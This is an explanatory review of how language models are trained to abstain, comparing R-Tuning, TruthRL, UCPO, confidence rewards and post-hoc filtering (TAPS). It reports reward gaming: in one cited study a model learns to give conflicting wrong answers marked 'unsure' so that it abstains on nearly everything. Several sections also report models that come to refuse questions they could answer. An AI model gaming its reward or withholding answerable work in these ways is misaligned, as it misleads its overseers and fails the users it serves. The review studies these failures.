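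Scores are now much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking by Artificial Analysis with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and gave no full answer to the remaining 9%. Its coverage was therefore about 91% and its selective risk about 13%.

On an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, which implies that it got 24% of the questions wrong and again gave no full answer to 9%. If the two rankings are comparable, the newer model makes half as many errors without abstaining more often. But Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, removing those that had become too easy or were public, so part of the difference may come from the changed questions.

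The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 this comes to about 57%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it abstained. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier ranking, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

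The company's overall Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Zong and colleagues made models guess after abstaining, but AA-Omniscience does not, so neither score shows whether a model abstained on the right questions. Claude Fable 5.2 might have correctly answered some of the 9% of questions it left without a full answer.

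## What happens when abstaining is one of the answers a model is trained to give?

Prompting alone does not make a model apply a threshold accurately. Abstention training instead teaches the model when to respond "I don't know". This can remove many errors, but developers have had trouble controlling how often the trained model answers, and under some conditions it learns to abstain on every question.

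### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The first methods used supervised fine-tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and checked its answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In another version, they replaced the answers to the questions it had got wrong with an expression of uncertainty.

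In the first version the model always gives an answer, so the probability of "sure" can serve as a confidence score. The researchers combined it with the probability of the answer and measured average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. On MMLU subjects used in training, it raised average precision from 51.9% to 68.9% for a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, but by less than one point for two smaller models.

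The labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, and training on them can make it abstain on questions it could have answered. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version that sampled 256 answers to each question and made "I don't know" the label if all were wrong. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It abstained on 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut accuracy, to 16.3%, so the "I don't know" labels were not the only cause.

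### Three outcomes and the threshold they imply

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, so the model learns from its current answers rather than from labels fixed in advance. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. More generally, let an abstention earn $r$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so the model should answer when

$$2p - 1 > r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

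Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore imply thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This is the same cost-based rule, except that the training reward now sets the costs.

GRPO applies the same threshold to the rollouts for each question. If shares $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ of a group are right, wrong and abstentions, the mean reward is $P_r - P_w + rP_u$. An abstention has a positive advantage when $r$ exceeds this mean, which simplifies to

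$$\frac{P_r}{P_r + P_w} < \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

The earlier example had one right rollout, six wrong ones and one abstention. The abstention's advantage rises from −0.38 under RLVR to +0.90 under TruthRL, which gives each wrong answer −0.54 and the right one +2.33. Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but by this formula abstention gets a negative advantage only if right answers outnumber wrong ones in the group.

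The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents to help it answer. Coverage and selective risk follow from the other columns:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 92.3% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 41% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 40% |
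| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 76.0% | 26% |

Compared with the two-outcome reward, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. It also avoided the problem R-Tuning had on GSM8K, abstaining on only 2.7% of the questions and getting 84.6% right.

### One point on the plane, and a score that hides it

Filtering finished answers gives a whole risk-coverage curve, but the TruthRL model in the table gives a single point, at 76% coverage and 26% risk. For the other 24% of questions it has written no answer, so there is nothing to release if a user wants higher coverage. A filter on the answers it does write can only lower coverage further. (R-Tuning's first version is an exception, since it always writes an answer.)

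This makes trained abstainers hard to compare. Wei and colleagues rank them by a truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also how the AA-Omniscience index works. With coverage $c$ and selective risk $R$, the score is

$$c(1-R) - cR = c\,(1 - 2R).$$

A higher score means lower risk if coverage is the same, but if coverage differs, it can just reflect how many questions the model answers. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right and 70% wrong, for a score of −40 points. Without judging which answers are wrong, it can raise its score to −20 by withholding a random half of them, or to 0 by withholding them all.

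Abstaining on every question would also have produced much of TruthRL's improvement. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four sets of factual questions from −38.7 to 5.7, while a model that never answered would have scored 0. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, TruthRL scored −1.7, which is worse than never answering.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Their truthfulness scores are 4.9 and 64, but the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The score fairly measures usefulness to someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right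 answer does good. To judge which model is better at choosing when to abstain, one has to compare their risk at the same coverage.

### Changing the reward barely changes coverage

If the abstention reward set the threshold in practice, a developer could at least train one model for each level of caution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training TruthRL with three rewards on three models and three sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents. Each cell gives coverage:

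| Model and questions | $r = -0.5$ (threshold 0.25) | $r = 0$ (threshold 0.5) | $r = 0.5$ (threshold 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 51.7% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.5% | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.1% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
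| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 74.2% | 77.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 91.7% | 90.1% | 92.4% |

In eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it varied by seven points, but in the wrong direction, because the model answered more often when the reward for abstaining was higher.

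The change in coverage seems too small, given how often the original Qwen2.5 model was right. When the researchers ranked its answers to Natural Questions by semantic entropy, the answers between 15% and 33% coverage were right about 53% of the time, and those between 33% and 51% coverage about 32% of the time. Moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 should have removed most of both groups. A small change would be correct if the models either knew a fact or had almost no chance of guessing it, because few questions would then fall between the thresholds.

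The error rates also suggest that the models did not follow the thresholds. With an abstention reward of 0.5, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being wrong is below 25%. In six of the nine settings, more than 29% of the answers were wrong, so on average they earned less than abstentions would have. (The automatic judge rejected some correct answers, so the true error rates are somewhat lower.)

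Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried lower rewards for abstaining with Qwen2.5. At −1, where an abstention earns no more than an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference.

Wei and colleagues got a different result on CRAG with retrieved documents, where coverage changed with the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave coverages of 84.6%, 76.0% and 66.3%, with selective risks of 32%, 26% and 24%. Retrieved documents may give the model clearer reasons for intermediate levels of confidence, but neither group tested this.

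Part of the rigidity may come from GRPO. Suppose a model abstains in seven of eight rollouts and answers in one. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether abstaining earns −0.5, 0 or 0.5. These cancel on average when the answer is right half the time, so all three rewards produce a threshold of 0.5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any penalty on errors, as long as a group rarely contains more than one answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used five rollouts per question, so the effect would apply to questions that their models answered in far fewer than one in five rollouts.

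### How training can drift towards silence

Che and colleagues' main result, which is more drastic, concerns a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for an error. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. TruthRL's standard reward has $\lambda = 1$.

Write the probability of answering as $a = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, so that raising $v$ makes the model answer more often. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ on average. Training also includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from the original model, whose value of $v$ was $v_0$. Gradient training then changes $v$ at the rate

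$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So the penalty, which developers often rely on to keep a model close to its starting point, weakens here as the model moves away from that point.

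The shared factor slows training without changing where the brackets equal zero. If every question had its own $v$, the model would still end up close to the right decision on each one, provided $\beta$ was small. Problems arise when questions share parameters. Suppose $\lambda = 4.5$, which implies a threshold of 0.82, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering has an expected reward of 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second, for an average of −1.475. A parameter change that makes all answers less likely therefore raises the average reward, even though answering the first half has a positive expected reward. By the time the model has stopped answering the second half, it has nearly stopped answering the first, and the gradient that could separate them is tiny.

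A simple case gives the speed of the collapse. Let all questions share one $v$, let answering lose $k$ on average, and ignore the pull back. Once $a$ is small,

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx -k a^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \approx \frac{1}{kt} \qquad \text{and the mean reward is} \qquad -ka \approx -\frac{1}{t}.$$

Che and colleagues prove that the same $1/t$ law holds, up to logarithmic factors, in a model where the decision also depends on a confidence signal. The mean reward rises steadily towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement while coverage disappears.

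The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose reward on average.
- Abstaining must be a separate action that the model chooses during training.
- The questions must share a bounded signal on which the decision depends.

For the law to hold, the pull towards the original model must also stay weak compared with the reward gradient, which the researchers checked in their runs. The law holds only for a limited period, because the model can eventually start answering again. The time this takes grows exponentially with how strongly the model's decision must come to depend on the confidence signal.

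A stronger penalty for drift helps less than one might expect, because never answering adds only a limited amount of drift. If the original model answers with probability 0.88, never answering adds about 2.1 to the measure of drift, which lowers the reward by 0.02 when $\beta = 0.01$. Measuring the drift in the opposite direction would remove this limit, but that is not the usual practice.

#### Experiments with language models

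Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. The model had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. They used an estimator that does not divide by the standard deviation, to rule out that side effect of GRPO.

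On 500 new questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model could still answer these questions correctly 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

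A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered to a median of 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65.

The experiments forced a choice at the first token and used a mixture built to produce the collapse, so they do not show how often ordinary training would collapse. TruthRL's results suggest that ordinary training often doesn't. On PopQA, more than half of the original Qwen2.5-7B model's answers were wrong even among the 37% with the lowest semantic entropy, so answering everything would have lost reward. After TruthRL training, the model still answered about 20% of the questions. Che and colleagues suggest that retrieved documents and careful selection of training data may explain TruthRL's success, but neither applies here. The collapse and the rigid coverage may be related, but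 a drift towards zero coverage does not explain why coverage settled near 20% on one set of questions and 75% on another.

#### Taking abstention out of training

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training, state a confidence $s$, and abstain only in use, when $s$ falls below a threshold. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha c + 1 - (s - c)^2.$$

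When $\alpha = 1$, this reward equals the RLCR reward plus a constant, so it gives the model the same weak incentive to improve on hard questions. Che and colleagues therefore recommend $\alpha > 1$, and they used $\alpha = 2$.

On the mixture that had led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, and cut the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run at 7 billion parameters ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In both cases a small trained layer computed the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiments do not test confidence that the model states in its output.

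### Adjusting the reward during training

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep abstention as an answer the model can give, but try to prevent it from abstaining almost never or almost always. They first trained models with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for an abstention. With these rewards, a model maximizes its expected reward by abstaining when its probability of being right is below the abstention reward. Qwen3-8B almost never abstained on mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B came to abstain on 100% of the training problems when the abstention reward was 0.5 or more.

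This fits the first condition for collapse. Before training, Qwen got about 75% of the mathematics test problems right and Llama about 19%, so with a threshold of 0.5, answering everything would gain reward for Qwen and lose it for Llama. Zeng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a bias in GRPO, which gives abstentions a negative advantage once a model is doing well. But with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, that happens only when more than 80% of the answers in a group are right, and answering then earns more on average than abstaining.

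UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u + P_w}\,(1 - P_u) \;-\; w\,\frac{P_r}{P_r + P_w}\,P_u,$$

where $w$ is normally 1. The first term rewards abstaining when errors are common, and the second discourages it when the model could have answered. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, $\gamma$ is 0.42. With two right, one wrong and five abstentions, it is −0.35.

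The sign of $\gamma$ depends on how often the model already abstains, so UCPO has no fixed threshold. If the model gets a question right in a third of its attempts, this formula implies that training encourages abstention until the model abstains about 53% of the time, and discourages it beyond that. With a fixed penalty for errors, the best policy would be either to always answer such a question or to always abstain.

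| Model and test | Right among answers, GRPO | Right among answers, UCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, general questions | 73.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general questions | 49.3% | 58.6% |

UCPO avoided the complete collapse. Llama abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems and 47% of the general questions, compared with about 80% of both without the adjustment in $\gamma$. The weight $w$ gives some control, but each value requires another training run. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy on the general questions that Llama answered from 58.6% to 54.5%, but improved a measure that also penalises abstaining.

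UCPO also discards every group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, which are the clearest cases for abstaining. This may be why UCPO did badly on PopQA when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it. After UCPO, the two Qwen models answered 37% and 41% of the questions, about twice as many as after TruthRL, and got 61% and 72% of those answers wrong.

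### Rewarding doubt about a particular answer

A model may give a well-supported answer on one attempt at a question and a wild guess on the next. An and Xu (2025) therefore judge each answer separately in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and the system treats "unsure" as an abstention. During training, the model writes ten responses per question, and a second model groups them by meaning. A response earns the confidence reward if it ends in "sure" and its group contains at least five responses, or if it ends in "unsure" and its group contains fewer.

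The model needed a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, the model learned to give wrong answers that disagreed with one another and to call them all "unsure", so it abstained on almost everything.

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and also tested it on TriviaQA. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the model keeps answering questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong. They compared their method with R-Tuning and with GRPO using one measure of uncertainty for the whole question:

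| Training | Reliability, ParaRel | Reliability, TriviaQA | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 26.3% |
| GRPO, uncertainty per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.3% |
| GRPO, confidence per answer | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.7% |

The original model answered 68.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so on unfamiliar questions R-Tuning lost more than half of the original model's correct answers, while the new method lost about a tenth. Judging each answer separately targeted abstention better, but agreement among responses is an imperfect guide to correctness. If eight of ten responses make the same mistake, the confidence reward trains the model to be confident in that mistake. The cut-off of five is also set during training, so a more cautious user would need a different model.

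### Putting the threshold in the prompt

The most direct way to keep a model's abstention adjustable after training is to give it the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tried this with Qwen3-4B. For each training problem, the researchers drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. The reward followed the benchmark rule of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts $t/(1-t)$ for an error, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability $p$ of being correct exceeded $t$.

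The model learned to abstain, but $t$ had little effect on when it did. It abstained too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still made errors at $t = 1$. The researchers attribute this to noise from constantly changing thresholds. Their use of GRPO could also have contributed, because it loses the size of the penalty when answers are rare.

They then had the model always answer and state a confidence, trained it with the average of the reward over all thresholds (the RLCR reward), and applied the threshold afterwards. They also tried PPO's second network, the critic, as a source of confidence. The models trained only on mathematics, and the tests were BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and the factual questions of SimpleQA. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE:

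| Model and confidence score | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME AUROC | BeyondAIME calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, written | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Correctness only, written | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Averaged reward, written | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

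With the averaged reward, raising the threshold now reduced errors, and the model could be made more or less cautious without retraining. Accuracy did not suffer, although a difference of a few points means little with only 100 problems. The critic ranked the mathematics answers almost as well and was better calibrated on them, without any reward for confidence. On SimpleQA it still ranked answers well, but its values were much too high, since the model got only 3% of the questions right.

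## Is it enough to train for accuracy and filter the answers afterwards?

Training for accuracy and filtering the answers afterwards does about as well as the best abstention training on the factual questions tried so far, and often better. Zhang and colleagues call this method Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The model learns only to answer correctly, a confidence score ranks its finished answers, and the user can move the threshold at any time. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing TruthRL's reward barely changes its coverage. TAPS depends heavily on the choice of confidence score, because accuracy training leaves some scores almost useless and others intact.

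### Better answers or better abstentions?

TruthRL has a lower error rate than its starting model with a filter applied. Averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% when Zhang and colleagues filtered the starting model's answers by semantic entropy at the same coverage. This difference can come from answering better or from withholding more of the answers that would have been wrong, and Zhang and colleagues derive an identity that separates the two effects.

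Suppose the starting model gets a share $r_0$ of $N$ questions wrong, and the trained model answers a share $c$ of them. Among the questions it answers, let $F$ be the number that change from wrong to right and $B$ the number that change from right to wrong. Among the questions it withholds, let $W$ be the number that the starting model got wrong. The trained model then makes $r_0N - (F - B) - W$ errors. Dividing by its $cN$ answers gives the selective risk:

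$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}, \qquad G_{\text{ans}} = \frac{F-B}{cN}, \qquad G_{\text{dis}} = \frac{W}{(1-c)N}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net gain in answering, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B started with about 398 errors per 1,000 TriviaQA questions. After TruthRL training, it answered 727 and withheld 273. The starting model had got 235 of the withheld questions wrong, and among the others TruthRL corrected 45 more answers than it spoiled. That leaves 118 errors in 727 answers:

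$$\frac{0.398}{0.727} - 0.061 - \frac{0.273}{0.727} \times 0.862 = 0.547 - 0.061 - 0.324 = 0.162.$$

A filter on the starting model can't correct any answers, so its $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero and all that matters is which answers it withholds. The table compares TruthRL with three filters that each withhold the same number of answers. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked in a second prompt whether its answer is true.

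| Method | Originally wrong, out of 273 withheld | Net answers corrected | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by log-probability | 119 | 0 | 38% |
| Filter by P(True) | 206 | 0 | 26% |
| Filter by semantic entropy | 237 | 0 | 22% |
| TruthRL | 235 | 45 | 16% |

On average across the nine settings, TruthRL was far better than the log-probability filter at selecting which questions to leave unanswered, but no better than semantic entropy. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL left unanswered, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for log-probability. TruthRL's net gain in answering averaged 5.1 percentage points and was positive in every setting.

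Small differences in $G_{\text{dis}}$ can still matter, because the identity multiplies them by $(1-c)/c$, which is 4 at 20% coverage. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B answered 20% of the questions after TruthRL training, and its $G_{\text{dis}}$ was one point below that of the starting model filtered by semantic entropy. This added about 4 points of risk, which outweighed the 1.2-point gain in answering, so the filtered starting model did better.

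The identity is exact, but it doesn't cleanly separate better answering from better abstention. It scores every abstention by whether the starting model's answer was right. If training would have turned a right answer into a wrong one, abstaining prevents an error but lowers $G_{\text{dis}}$. And because $G_{\text{ans}}$ counts only the questions that the trained model answers, a model can raise it partly by abstaining where training didn't help. A more direct test is to train a model for accuracy alone and check whether filtering its answers afterwards is enough.

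### Comparing methods at the same coverage

The first stage of TAPS trains the model using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. This reward produces the same GRPO advantages as the RLVR reward of 1 or 0. The second stage ranks the answers by a confidence score.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B separately on each of three question sets: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory. R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO started from the same models and used the same questions. TAPS released as many answers as each abstention-trained model gave, starting with the most confident, so that coverage was equal in each comparison.

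The probe was a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token of its response. It learned from the model's graded answers to the training questions, which reinforcement learning had already used, but it still worked on new ones. The table gives the average risk over the nine settings, with TruthRL's results also averaged over its three abstention rewards:

| At the coverage of | That method | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
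|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With the probe, TAPS's average risk was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's, 9.4 points lower than UCPO's and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a filter on the model they started from, so in these settings users would have been better off with the filter than with the abstention training.

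The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. TAPS with the probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, it had the lower risk in all nine, by an average of 5.1 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, it had the lower risk in only eight of 18, and TruthRL's average risk was 0.3 points lower. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because they use only nine TAPS models, each tested against three versions of TruthRL with similar coverage.

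The largest gaps were on PopQA with Qwen3-8B, where 31% to 35% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with about 25% for TAPS. But with semantic entropy on the starting model, only 27% to 29% were wrong. Part of the gap therefore comes from TruthRL doing poorly on this model rather than from a benefit of accuracy training.

Zhang and colleagues also added a filter to TruthRL by fitting a probe to the answers that Qwen3-8B still gave after TruthRL training. On TriviaQA, its risk-coverage curve largely overlapped with TAPS's. On Natural Questions and PopQA, TruthRL with the probe was competitive with TAPS at low coverage and sometimes better, but TAPS was better at the higher coverages that both could reach. A hospital that needs very few errors works at low coverage, so the case for TAPS is weaker there than the averages suggest.

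### What accuracy training does to the order

Compared with the starting model at the same coverage, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points. Risk fell in all 45 comparisons that used the probe, and the nine exceptions all used semantic entropy.

Seven of the nine exceptions were on Natural Questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on that set show what went wrong. Each cell gives the risk before accuracy training, then after it:

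| Coverage | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 19.8% → 36.9% | 28.2% → 23.8% |
| 32.5% | 34.5% → 40.6% | 38.7% → 31.1% |
| 50.6% | 46.3% → 43.3% | 47.1% → 38.6% |

Before training, semantic entropy was the better score at low coverage. After training, the risk hardly fell as the filter became stricter, and at 14.7% coverage it was almost twice as high as before training. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's samples more alike. Semantic entropy here compares ten samples. If all ten agree on many wrong answers as well as right ones, those answers tie for the highest confidence, and the filter picks among them at random.

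Accuracy training made the model more accurate, but a user who still filtered answers with semantic entropy and required few errors would have been worse off. The probe didn't have this problem, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model's activations.

Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points across all settings. For the two Qwen models, most changes in AUROC were modest. For Llama, log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking answers, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

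AURC still fell in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, in many of them despite a lower AUROC. More correct answers lower risk even when the ranking doesn't improve. In the other eight, the ranking worsened enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

### Changing the score instead of the reward

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment that amounts to another test of the recipe, although they designed it to show that RLSR works with any confidence score. They took the RLVR model they had trained on HotpotQA and ranked its answers by three different scores. They also retrained RLCR and RLSR with each score in the reward. At test time, self-consistency used eight responses per question. Each cell gives AURC on HotpotQA, then on six unfamiliar sets:

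| Confidence score | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
| Log-probability | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| Self-consistency | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.37 |

Replacing the RLVR model's written confidence with self-consistency lowered its AURC on HotpotQA by 0.19 without retraining. Keeping the written confidence and changing the reward to RLSR lowered it by 0.12. Among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, 78.5% were correct for RLVR with self-consistency, compared with 66.0% for RLSR with written confidence.

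With answers ranked by self-consistency, RLSR led RLVR by only 0.02 on HotpotQA and 0.01 on the unfamiliar sets, which is too little to rely on without repeated training runs. The reward for selection therefore seems to matter mainly when the system has to rank answers by what the model writes. Using self-consistency in the RLCR reward appears to have hurt, since plain RLVR had a better AURC when its answers were ranked by the same score.

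The RLVR model's AURC with written confidence was 0.56, about equal to its error rate, so the written numbers carried almost no information about which answers were right. Given the accuracy implied by its ECE, a perfect ranking of its answers would have an AURC of about 0.21. Ranking by self-consistency closed roughly half of that gap. After correctness training, the model's distribution of answers therefore still contained a good deal of ranking information, but its written confidence didn't reflect it.

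Log-probability recovered almost none of this information, which is surprising because the token probabilities of Damani and colleagues' RLVR model ranked HotpotQA answers fairly well. Luo and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the response, while Damani and colleagues used only the answer tokens. Including the reasoning tokens may have obscured the more useful signal from the answer.

Self-consistency isn't enough for every model. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA answers without reasoning, and the model reached an AURC of only 0.51 with eight samples.

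Self-consistency uses eight responses per question instead of one. On short tasks, it can take less than eight times as many tokens as RLCR, because the RLVR model doesn't need to write an analysis of its uncertainty. At the average lengths of Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA responses, eight RLVR responses would take about 740 tokens, three times as many as one RLCR response. When a model reasons over thousands of tokens, the analysis is a small part of the response, so the ratio approaches eight. The samples can run in parallel, so the user need not wait eight times as long.

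A probe would avoid most of this extra computation, but Luo and colleagues did not test one. Zhang and colleagues cite RLSR but did not include it in their experiments, and no published study appears to compare TAPS with RLSR directly. The closest substitute is the result for RLVR with self-consistency, which comes from one model trained on one set of questions with small adapters.

### Information that the model does not report

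Other experiments also show a gap between what a model writes and what its internals contain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B wrote a confidence at the top of the scale for 97.7% of its answers. This written confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the entropy of the model's token probabilities. Probes on the same model had AUROCs ranging from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.84 in a middle layer.

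Teaching the model to report this information proved difficult. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. But they kept only questions where the most common answer was correct, and on most of these all ten samples were right. Nearly every training target was therefore 95%, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence.

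Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested whether correctness training changes a model's internal information. At each of 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, they planted arithmetic errors in GSM8K solutions and trained probes to detect them. Between the first and last checkpoints, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The probes' AUROC for the main type of error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, a range smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

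To check the method, Bangera and Gupta trained similar probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but were near chance on the reasoning steps. So the flat result for planted errors isn't simply due to the method being unable to detect change.

The experiment supports the idea that correctness training leaves internal error signals intact, but it tested only a mild case. The first checkpoint was already 200 steps into training, and accuracy changed little after that. Recognising a planted error is also easier than judging one's own answer. Bangera and Gupta suggest that a probe trained early could be reused on later checkpoints without refitting. But they trained a new probe at each checkpoint, so a stable AUROC doesn't show that an old probe would still work.

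The evidence that post-training changes the distribution of sampled answers is stronger. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and compared the share of samples in the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. In pretrained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two matched well regardless of size. Instruction-tuned versions were often overconfident, as the paper's theory predicts for reinforcement learning that maximises reward. Overconfidence alone need not harm a filter, but when samples agree on almost every question, the scores take fewer distinct values and so are less able to rank the answers. This is consistent with the failure of semantic entropy on Natural Questions.

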